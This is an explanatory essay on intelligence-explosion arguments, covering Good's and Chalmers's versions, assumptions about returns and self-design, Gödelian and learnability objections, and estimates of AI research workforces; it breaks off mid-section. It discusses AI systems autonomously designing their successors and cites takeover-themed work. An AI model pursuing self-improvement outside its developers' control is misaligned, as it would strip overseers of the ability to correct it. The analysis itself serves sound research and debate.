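# What intelligence-explosion arguments assume: algorithmic minds, diminishing returns and self-design

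## The argument for an intelligence explosion and what it takes for granted

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in artificial intelligence (AI) capability caused by AI systems building better successors, which in turn build better ones. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965. For decades afterwards, people discussed the idea mostly outside universities, on internet forums and in popular books. Economists and AI companies now discuss it too, because the companies are handing a growing part of the work of building new systems to existing ones.

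The argument is that an AI system could do research that leads to a better AI system, which would then take over the research. For example, if a system finds a way to run AI models on half the computing power, its owners can put twice as many copies to work on the same chips, and the doubled workforce can look for the next saving. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better at AI research, and the larger workforce produces better AI, which enlarges the workforce again.

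Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for the loop, but writers disagree about what it covers. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that no system does this yet. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it much more broadly. He includes cases where humans still do almost all the work, where the AI builds an entirely new system instead of editing its own files, and where the gains soon peter out. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement is any process in which AI contributes to making better AI, whether or not progress speeds up, so using the term has the advantage of not assuming an explosion. Nor does it require a single program to rewrite its own code. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the defining feature is that improvements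 from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, and a mixture of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres can have that feature.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

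Part of Good's argument follows. If people designed the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design something better than the best that people can design, and so something better than itself. But that establishes only one improved machine, and Good supports the steps after it only with the word "unquestionably".

Defining a machine does not show that anyone can build it. The design step must also repeat, with the second machine making a third and the third a fourth, and Ord points out that this repetition is only implicit in Good's text. Even if the step repeats, the improvements may shrink too quickly to add up to much. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than its human designers on some scale, its successor 5% better again, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, yet none ever gets as much as 22% beyond the human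 starting point. The improvements could also come too slowly. A series that produced one new machine per century would improve without end but would look nothing like an explosion to the people living through it. Finally, a machine that could design a successor might not do so, because it has no wish to or because somebody stops it.

Good was more tentative about the engineering than about the conclusion. He conceded in his abstract that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry but declined to guess what principles later machines would devise.

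### Chalmers's version, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, grades machines by comparison with people. "AI" is his label for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

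1. Equivalence: AI will arrive before long.
2. Extension: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that superintelligence will arrive before too long. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is more cautious than the forecasts he lists. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030.

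Every premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, a lack of interest and an effective ban. Chalmers defines the term narrowly because the conclusion would be almost empty if anything that blocked superintelligence counted as a defeater.

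He gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and engineers should eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. Second, evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since beyond a certain point a better emulation only resembles the brain more closely. Machine learning is more promising, because whoever reaches human-level intelligence with a learning algorithm can probably improve the algorithm or train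 for longer.

The amplification premise repeats Good's reasoning but sets a minimum size for each step. AI₁ is the first AI+ system, AI₀ is its creator, and δ (delta) is the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers stipulates that a new system belongs to the series only if it exceeds its creator's intelligence by at least δ. The shrinking series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% therefore fails to qualify at its second step. If every member of the series creates another, the gains cannot fall below δ, so a finite number of them must add up to superintelligence. If δ is treated as a ratio instead, with a gain of 10% per generation and superintelligence set at a hundred times the human level, 49 generations would be enough.

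Given this stipulation, the arithmetic holds, and the argument depends on whether each system can create the next. Chalmers answers with the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. AI₀ created a system δ better than itself. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀, so by the thesis it is a correspondingly better designer and can create a system δ better than AI₁. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and every later member. Chalmers calls the thesis the argument's most crucial assumption, but he requires it to hold only within some class of systems, for one value of δ, and over perhaps a hundred generations.

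*The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers's answer to his commentators, describes a parody that shows how much the argument depends on proportionality. A teacher in one of his audiences proposed a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody matches Good's wording almost clause for clause. Chalmers doubts that proportionality applies to teaching, because a teacher who is 10% better than a colleague need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to maintain that designing AI is different in this respect.

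The argument also assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured on a scale. Chalmers grants that people may dispute both assumptions, and he gives a version that needs neither. It starts with any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create still better programmers. If other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rise along with it, they will explode too. This version assumes a correlation between abilities instead of a single measure of intelligence.

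### Three assumptions and where they enter

Both versions of the argument lean on three assumptions, and each has its own place in the loop of system, research and better system.

The algorithm assumption is that a computer program can implement human-level general intelligence. It enters at the start of the loop, where an AI system takes up the research, and so at Chalmers's equivalence premise. Chalmers does not commit to it. He writes that his argument does not require an AI to be a computational system, and that a machine using some non-algorithmic physical process would serve as well. Most current accounts do need the assumption, because they concern a software intelligence explosion, in which all the progress comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. The AI researchers in these accounts have to be programs, which their owners can copy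 and edit.

Research must then produce a better system, which requires the self-design assumption that an AI system can cope with the complexity of designing its own successor. Good makes this assumption tacitly when he lists machine design among the intellectual activities. By his definition, the ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any person, but it may still not be good enough to design its successor, because the system it has to improve may be far more complicated than anything people have designed. In Chalmers's version, the assumption first appears in the extension premise, if AI takes part in extending the method, and then again at every step of the amplification.

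The returns assumption is that each round of improvement makes the system capable enough to complete the next, harder round. The argument relies on it when the improved system begins another round. Good leaves it unstated when he writes of "even better machines", and Chalmers's proportionality thesis is a strong form of it. The returns assumption can fail while the self-design assumption holds, and vice versa, though the two are easily confused. A system might understand its own design perfectly and find only trivial improvements left to make, or it might miss large improvements because it doesn't understand its own workings well enough.

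### How fast is an explosion?

How much counts as "enough" depends on the kind of growth. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, as a bank balance does at a fixed interest rate. In faster-than-exponential growth, the factor itself keeps rising. An extreme form, which Ord calls singular growth, reaches infinity at a finite date in a model. The figures below are for a capability that starts at 1.

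| Kind of growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: adds 1 each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponential: doubles each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Faster than exponential: multiplies by 2, then 4, then 8, then 16 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Singular: the first doubling takes two years, each later one half as long as the one before | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | no finite value |

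The singular case comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers whose speed they improve. Each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next. After three years their progress is no better than linear, and the explosive growth comes in the fourth. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since machines could think ever faster without thinking any better. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real process to follow such a curve all the way; the model stops fitting at some point before the singularity. The word "singularity" strictly refers only to this case, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, note that people commonly use it for any rapid take-off of AI.

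A feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI can exist without any of the faster kinds of growth. If AI assistants make a laboratory three times as productive and then improve no further, the laboratory works faster, but its pace does not keep rising. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the point with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, while warning that the behaviour of uranium is not evidence about minds. The reactor's behaviour depended on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. When that number is below one, a chain reaction dies away. At 1.0006, the value reached in Chicago, the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the reactor down. In a bomb, the number is well above two. Neutrons set off further neutrons in all three cases, but only the bomb explodes. Yudkowsky calls the corresponding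 cases for AI "fizzle", "combustion" and "explosion".

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe that most technologies have feedback loops of some kind. They look instead for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a far stricter usage than Good's or Chalmers's. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, use the term much more loosely and would accept even a century-long climb to a thousand times the human level as an explosion of sorts. Authors who seem to disagree about whether an explosion will happen may therefore be forecasting much the same thing. There is less dispute about the gap between a feedback loop and an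 explosion. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving systems, cautions that even demonstrated gains over a few generations do not necessarily imply sustained acceleration.

### Who states the assumptions openly

How hidden the three assumptions are depends on the author. Good states none of them as an assumption in his famous passage. Loosemore and Goertzel are much more open. They name "one absolute prerequisite", that the AI must be smart enough to understand its own design. They also say they take for granted that someone can build such a system, and they describe digital computers as the working assumption of nearly everyone in their field. They are less explicit about returns. They consider a list of possible bottlenecks and reject each one, but they don't say how much improvement a round must bring for the next round to succeed.

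Yudkowsky reverses this emphasis. He remarks that many people have questioned "Good's unquestionable", and the open problem of his paper is what returns come from reinvesting cognitive gains. He leaves it to other writers to address arguments that artificial minds are impossible in principle.

Recent economic models express the returns assumption as a number in an equation. Ord describes a common starting point, in which AI can already do research as well as a human and the total amount of AI labour equals the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. This assumes that doubling efficiency is as good as doubling the workforce. Ord says such a model describes an "efficiency explosion", since the researchers in it multiply without getting smarter. Cunningham and colleagues assign each link in the loop an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes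 when one input rises by 1%. They use these elasticities to derive the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and they state that Good's explosion may not follow if returns diminish or if some input becomes a bottleneck.

The other two assumptions are harder to find in the equations because neither has its own symbol. A model that starts with AI doing research already assumes that a program can do it. Self-design is included in the elasticity that links AI capability to new algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues admit that the form of this link is not obvious, because it depends on poorly understood returns to intelligence.

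## Can human-level intelligence be an algorithm?

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow step by step without judgement. In 1936 the mathematicians Alan Turing and Alonzo Church gave equivalent definitions of what such instructions can compute. Turing's definition uses an imaginary device, the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. Given enough time, it can do any computation an ordinary computer can, including running a neural network. But Turing and Church also proved that some precisely stated problems have no algorithm. One is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program, whether it will ever stop. Human thought might therefore include a task that no algorithm can do.

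An algorithm can also exist but take too long to be useful. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, call a problem computable if an algorithm for it can exist, and tractable if at least one such algorithm is fast enough to use. "Fast enough" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube.

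### A weak and a strong reading

The assumption that human-level intelligence can be an algorithm has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that some computation can perform at human level, no matter how large it is or how little anyone understands it. The strong reading is that intelligence is a compact program that someone could read and rewrite. A simulation of every cell in a brain would satisfy the weak reading even if its builders learned nothing from it about how thinking works.

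Some familiar objections count only against the strong reading. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a web page of objections and replies, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who compares minds to cities. Both are vast structures whose parts depend on each other intricately, so Hanson expects them to improve gradually and doubts that any "super mind theory" could bring huge gains all at once. The page also quotes Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer turned brain researcher, who holds that intelligence comes largely from experience and training and "isn't a matter of writing software". Even if both men are right, a machine could still reach human-level intelligence, because a computer can run a vast structure and a program can be trained. They would be wrong only if an AI system could become far more intelligent by rewriting a few lines of its own code.

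Objections to the weak reading have to show more. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the limit they assert. Human-level language might be uncomputable, computable but intractable, or tractable but impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data. The models might be unable to represent it. Or language might not be a computational process at all, so asking a computer to produce it would be a category error. Guerzhoy finds that many arguments that appear to assert a stronger limit are really claims about learning.

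### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have both argued that human thought is uncomputable. They start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. For any consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore leaves G unproved, which makes G true. Lucas's argument has four steps:

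1. A machine that does mathematics is equivalent to some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, it has a sentence G that the machine cannot prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The same holds for every machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

The third step is weak because Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can derive that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that the system is consistent. People can be fairly confident of this for a small textbook system, but they could hardly check it for a program that reproduces everything a mathematician might ever assert. Such a program might well be inconsistent, since mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves. The first step is doubtful too, because a program that guesses,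 makes mistakes and corrects them need not behave like a consistent list of theorems. Chalmers also thinks the Gödelian arguments fail.

Penrose also hypothesizes that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that his argument also covers machines that use such processes. But this reply does not work for a software intelligence explosion, because if intelligence needed special quantum hardware, the owners of an AI researcher could not run more copies of it on the chips they already had.

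### What the AI proofs of 2026 show

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that, working with Claude, the company's AI system, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, instead of an ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians confirmed the result with several proof-checkers the next day. Mathematical discovery had long been the favourite example of something that people do by insight and machines cannot do at all. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment when they realised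 that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

It is harder to say how much of the insight was Claude's. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The OpenAI results are less famous but better evidence on this point, because a person who types one prompt contributes little beyond the question. The two cases show that ordinary programs on digital chips can find proofs that mathematicians had looked for without success. Anyone who still holds that mathematical insight cannot be computed must add that finding such proofs does not require it, or that people supplied it. The claim is then no longer a reason to expect machines to fail at research mathematics.

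The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't affect the logic of Lucas's argument, because it is a derivation inside a formal system and Lucas never denied that machines can derive theorems. A program that worked through every possible Lean proof in order of length would eventually have found this one, as it would for any statement that has a proof, though not within the lifetime of the universe. The result showed that a machine could find this proof with a feasible search.

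These successes also do not amount to a general method. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues that the theories of computability and complexity accurately measure how hard it is to discover proofs. No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof from the usual axioms, and solving any number of famous problems does not change that limit. But the limit is evidence that people have an advantage over machines only if some other argument has already shown that people are not computational.

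The proof also does not show whether Claude understands mathematics. Torres notes that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. For the intelligence explosion, performance matters more than understanding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to carry over to anything "you can definitely test", including making better AI. Whether they do depends on how reliable the available tests are. Lean can check a proof conclusively, but an idea for a better AI system may look good in a small trial and fail in a large one.

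### Can a Turing-level system create something beyond itself?

Turing-level systems can compute whatever a Turing machine can. Super-Turing systems, if any exist, could also solve problems such as the halting problem. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, one of the commentators Chalmers answered in 2012, argues mainly that a Turing-level system can never create a super-Turing one, so a series that begins with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. He adds that humans are super-Turing and AI is only Turing-level, which would mean that AI cannot even match people.

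Chalmers gives four answers, two to each argument. He first denies that intelligence depends on computational class. If humans are Turing-level systems, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class, yet they differ enormously in intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of that class, so Turing-level machines could be much more intelligent than Einstein.

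Chalmers also questions whether a Turing-level system is unable to create a super-Turing one. The theory of computation rules this out only if the system is limited to its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no algorithm can reproduce, an AI could observe and manipulate them. It could send computable instructions to laboratory equipment, which could then assemble a super-Turing machine.

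Chalmers objects that there is little reason to believe that humans are super-Turing. Bringsjord does not argue for this claim in his commentary, and the Gödelian arguments he relies on elsewhere have the weaknesses described above. Even if humans were super-Turing, their powers would presumably come from natural processes in the brain, which engineers could try to use in an artificial system. Anyone who believes that humans exceed the Turing level has little reason to accept Bringsjord's assumption that the resources for building AI are limited to that level.

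The answer about mice and Einstein is enough to defeat the main argument. If Bringsjord counted only super-Turing machines as superintelligent, his conclusion would no longer concern what Chalmers and Good were discussing, since a Turing-level machine could surpass every human at every intellectual task and still not count. The two answers that appeal to non-computational processes in nature are more speculative and, like the reply to Penrose, don't help the case for a software intelligence explosion.

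### Understanding, bodies, culture and life

Other critics doubt that intelligence consists of processing information. Among Chalmers's commentators, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought that AI would lack understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen that it would lack a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn that it would lack a culture. Chalmers replies that his argument does not depend on equating intelligence with information processing, and that a reader can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout. In his view, brain emulation and evolution are still reasons to expect machines with human-level understanding, and machines that understand more should be able to create machines that understand even more.

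The substitution works if understanding is an ability that shows in a system's behaviour. If it is an inner state that a perfect imitation could lack, Greenfield can deny that an emulated brain would have it. The philosopher John Searle took a position of this kind when he argued that running a program is never enough to give a system thoughts about anything. For such cases, Chalmers had already stipulated in 2010 that he measures intelligence wholly by behaviour. This suits the subject, because a system that designs a better successor continues the feedback loop whether or not it has any inner understanding.

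Chalmers proposes building in bodies and culture. An AI can have a robotic body and live among other intelligent systems, or engineers can simulate a brain together with its surroundings. Heylighen suggests that an AI without values would improve more and more slowly until it levelled off, and that values need a rich environment. Chalmers gives the same reply, that an AI can have such an environment.

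These replies answer the charge of impossibility, but the simulations they describe would take a long time to develop. In a rough estimate that he calls unscientific, Chalmers allows about one century to simulate individual brain cells and their connections, another for whatever else in the brain matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third for the body and its environment. That timescale is compatible with an argument about what will happen within centuries, but not with a forecast for the next few years if human-level performance really required all of this simulation. A robot also has to wait for the physical world to respond, however fast its chips are. The embodiment objection therefore still holds as a claim about speed, despite Chalmers's reply.

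In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody can engineer a machine with human-level intelligence. They reason that a computer can run only what mathematics can model, and that mathematics cannot perfectly model a system as complex as the human brain and nervous system. Their conclusion follows only if the machine has to be a perfect model of a human, but a machine could match people at mathematics or engineering while differing from them in many other ways. The limits of present-day mathematics also don't prove that better methods are impossible.

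The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that the crucial difference between organisms and algorithms is that organisms build and maintain themselves. Some things in their surroundings therefore matter to them, whereas an algorithm works on a problem that somebody else has framed. If he is right, AI could still do research on well-framed problems, such as how to make a model cheaper to run, but would probably be poor at deciding which problems deserve attention. The mathematical results of 2026 do little to test that idea, because the Riemann hypothesis was famous long before Claude existed and a person wrote each of OpenAI's prompts.

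### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that the mind is a computation, and so that a program which behaves like a person exists. They argue that nobody could find it by learning from data. Their result, the Ingenia Theorem, takes its name from Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something b that a human might do in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones. The number n is the maximum length of the string that describes a situation. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set that would be human-like in situation s. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

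Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction |Bₛ| / |B| is the success rate of random guessing. If 4 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds about 0.4% of the time, and A only has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n). Ingenia's method only has to work with some small probability, δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations grow more complex, provided they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Ingenia's data contain no errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, present or future.

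Even so, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her task is intractable. They start from a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets samples of n-bit inputs with one-bit answers and must decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

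Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could feed it the puzzle's samples as though they were situations and behaviours, run it several times, and test the best resulting program on fresh samples. If that program beat chance, the solver would know that the first case held. Ingenia's method would then solve an NP-hard puzzle quickly. Because Hirahara's proof uses randomised reductions, the contradiction also depends on the assumption that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. Guerzhoy describes assumptions of this kind as widely believed but unproven.

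Van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof does not support this, because the meaning of D changes. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but the proof lets it be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learned human behaviour might fail on the puzzle's artificial data, in which case there would be no contradiction. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

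Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. Every step still goes through, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The proof would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Real tasks have structure that a learning method can exploit. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess, and photographs have regularities that suit certain kinds of neural network.

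A defender might answer that people can carry out any algorithm, including the scrambling functions used in cryptography, so some human behaviour is unlearnable after all. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They can do more with pen and paper, but the written steps would then be available as data, which would make learning easier. If the steps stay secret, as with a message encrypted with a secret random key, no machine can learn to predict the output, but nobody would count that as a failure of intelligence.

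The size limit K matters too. In Hirahara's construction, whenever a good short program exists, it computes a linear function, and textbook algebra quickly finds a function that fits the data. An engineer with enough memory to store one coefficient for each input bit could therefore handle these cases easily. The hard part is deciding whether a short program can do the same job, and the weak reading does not require the program to be short. However, Hirahara notes that, under cryptographic assumptions, learning arbitrary functions is hard even without a size limit. Guerzhoy's objection about D applies to that result as well.

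Even a sound proof would have only partly addressed intelligence-explosion arguments, because Ingenia has to match what people do. An intelligence explosion needs systems that are good at AI research, and those may think and behave quite unlike people.

Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is tractable to learn, but in the 2026 paper he argues against the broader view that no physical process can tractably produce human-level language. Evolution was a physical process and it produced people, so either the problem is tractable or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. The second option is more plausible than it sounds, because only planets where the event happened have anyone to observe it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised this selection effect against Chalmers's own argument from evolution, and he takes it seriously enough to rest his case mainly on brain emulation.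 He also agrees with them that intelligence in octopuses, which evolved separately from ours, is some evidence that intelligence did not arise by luck alone.

### Why the weak reading is not enough

Suppose engineers emulate a human researcher's brain, cell by cell, and the emulation fills a data centre and thinks at a tenth of human speed. The weak reading is then true, but the laboratory has gained only one slow and very expensive researcher. The engineers copied a structure without learning which parts of it matter, and the emulated researcher knows no more about its own neurons than the original did, so neither is well placed to build something more intelligent.

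The strong reading, that intelligence is a compact program, would support the case for an intelligence explosion much more than the weak reading does. Such a program would probably take little computing power to run, and any system able to read it could look for ways to improve it. But there is much less evidence for the strong reading, and today's leading AI systems do not fit it. Engineers write a fairly short program that trains a neural network, and the trained network is a huge collection of numbers that nobody wrote and that people can only partly interpret. An AI system can still work on its successor by changing the training program, which it can read, and letting training set the numbers. Whether that leads to an intelligence explosion depends partly on how much computing power each AI researcher uses and how hard the next improvement to the training program is to find. The weak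 reading could be true whatever the answers to those questions are.

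## From one program to a workforce of copies

If a program that emulates a researcher needs a whole data centre to run, it adds one researcher to a laboratory, but if it needs only a thousandth of the data centre, the laboratory can run a thousand copies at once. Most current arguments for an intelligence explosion rely on this multiplication. They assume that research labour grows with the number of chips and the efficiency of the software, and that the work of the copies adds up much as the work of separate people does.

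### What software allows

Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, and the next one has to start from the beginning. An AI model is expensive to train, but the company only has to train it once and can then copy the file as often as it likes. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) expects copying software minds to be as cheap as copying data is today. He expects the only costs to be developing the original and the memory and computing power that the copies use.

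The company can run the copies on the chips it needed for training. According to *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, the more a model costs to train, the more copies of it the training budget can run, provided that the extra money goes on both a larger model and more training data. This follows from a rule of thumb about tokens, the words or pieces of words that AI models read and write. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token of data for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. Running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it writes. The computing power that trained a model on 20 trillion tokens could therefore write about 60 trillion tokens with it, whatever the model's size.

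Programs also don't need to sleep. A week has 168 hours and a normal working week about 40, so a program that does as much per hour as a person can do about four times as much in a week. Its owners can make it think faster by moving it to faster chips. They can also edit one copy, compare it with the original on test tasks, and install the better version everywhere. Alan Chan and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that an improved system can be used for AI research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years to design and manufacture.

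### The labour equation

Economic models reduce all this to one line:

research labour = chips × efficiency

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes the equation as X = ν(A)Z. X is AI labour, measured in researcher-equivalents. Z is "chips", the stock of computing power available for running AI researchers. ν(A) is "efficiency", the research output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI can already do, where A is the level of AI technology. In a software intelligence explosion Z stays fixed, so AI labour can grow only as fast as ν(A).

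Chan and colleagues use the same relation in the form E = kA, where E is effective research labour and the constant k includes the chips. They justify it for two kinds of progress. If models need less compute to run, the relation follows directly, because the number of copies rises in proportion. If models need less compute to train, the company gets a more capable model but no extra copies. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

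Both factors have been growing fast. *Economic impact of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that since 2023 the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A company that triples its budget while the price falls 13-fold can buy 39 times as much of the same performance a year later.

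That figure probably overstates the growth in research labour. Companies spend much of the budget on training, and they will want their newest model to do the research even if last year's is cheaper. The fall in price also comes partly from better chips, which do not count towards a software intelligence explosion.

### From computing power to a number of researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate that the computing power available to a single leading AI company could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level. Their calculation needs two numbers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. So:

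10,000,000,000,000 tokens a day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20,000,000 researchers

They allow for a tenfold error either way in the second number, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a 2025 estimate for GPT-5. Its median is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about what to count as one person's daily work.

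| What stands for a person's working day | Amount | Resulting workforce |
|---|---|---|
| AI runs of up to eight hours on research tasks (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 tokens | 20 million |
| Human thought at 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| What GPT-5 writes on software tasks that take people eight hours in all (Epoch AI) | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
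| Computation in a human brain (Epoch AI) | 10¹⁵ operations a second, all day | about 100,000 |

The figure in the last row is about one-seventieth of Epoch AI's median. It assumes that an AI worker needs as much computation as a brain, while the token methods start from what current models use. Neither approach is based on measurements of an expert-level AI researcher, because none was available.

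Chan and colleagues therefore assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. Their conclusion can hold even if the true cost is much higher. If a day of expert work took a hundred times as many tokens, the company would still have 200,000 researcher-equivalents. It would have only 2,000 if the work took ten thousand times as many, and the AI workforce would then be no larger than the human one.

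The 500,000 tokens also measure only how much the models wrote in the time allowed, whether or not the result was as good as a day's work by an expert. The ten trillion tokens a day are OpenAI's whole capacity for running models, so using all of it for research would leave nothing for customers. Epoch AI adds that its own figure applies only to tasks that AI can already do, and does not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

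### Are a thousand copies worth a thousand researchers?

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and the researcher Tom Davidson have jointly defended the intelligence explosion. In a debate with Kirk-Giannini, a critic of their model objected that each new human researcher brings different ideas, training and experience, while a second copy of an AI brings nothing the first lacked. Giving an AI model more computing power also yields shrinking gains in accuracy.

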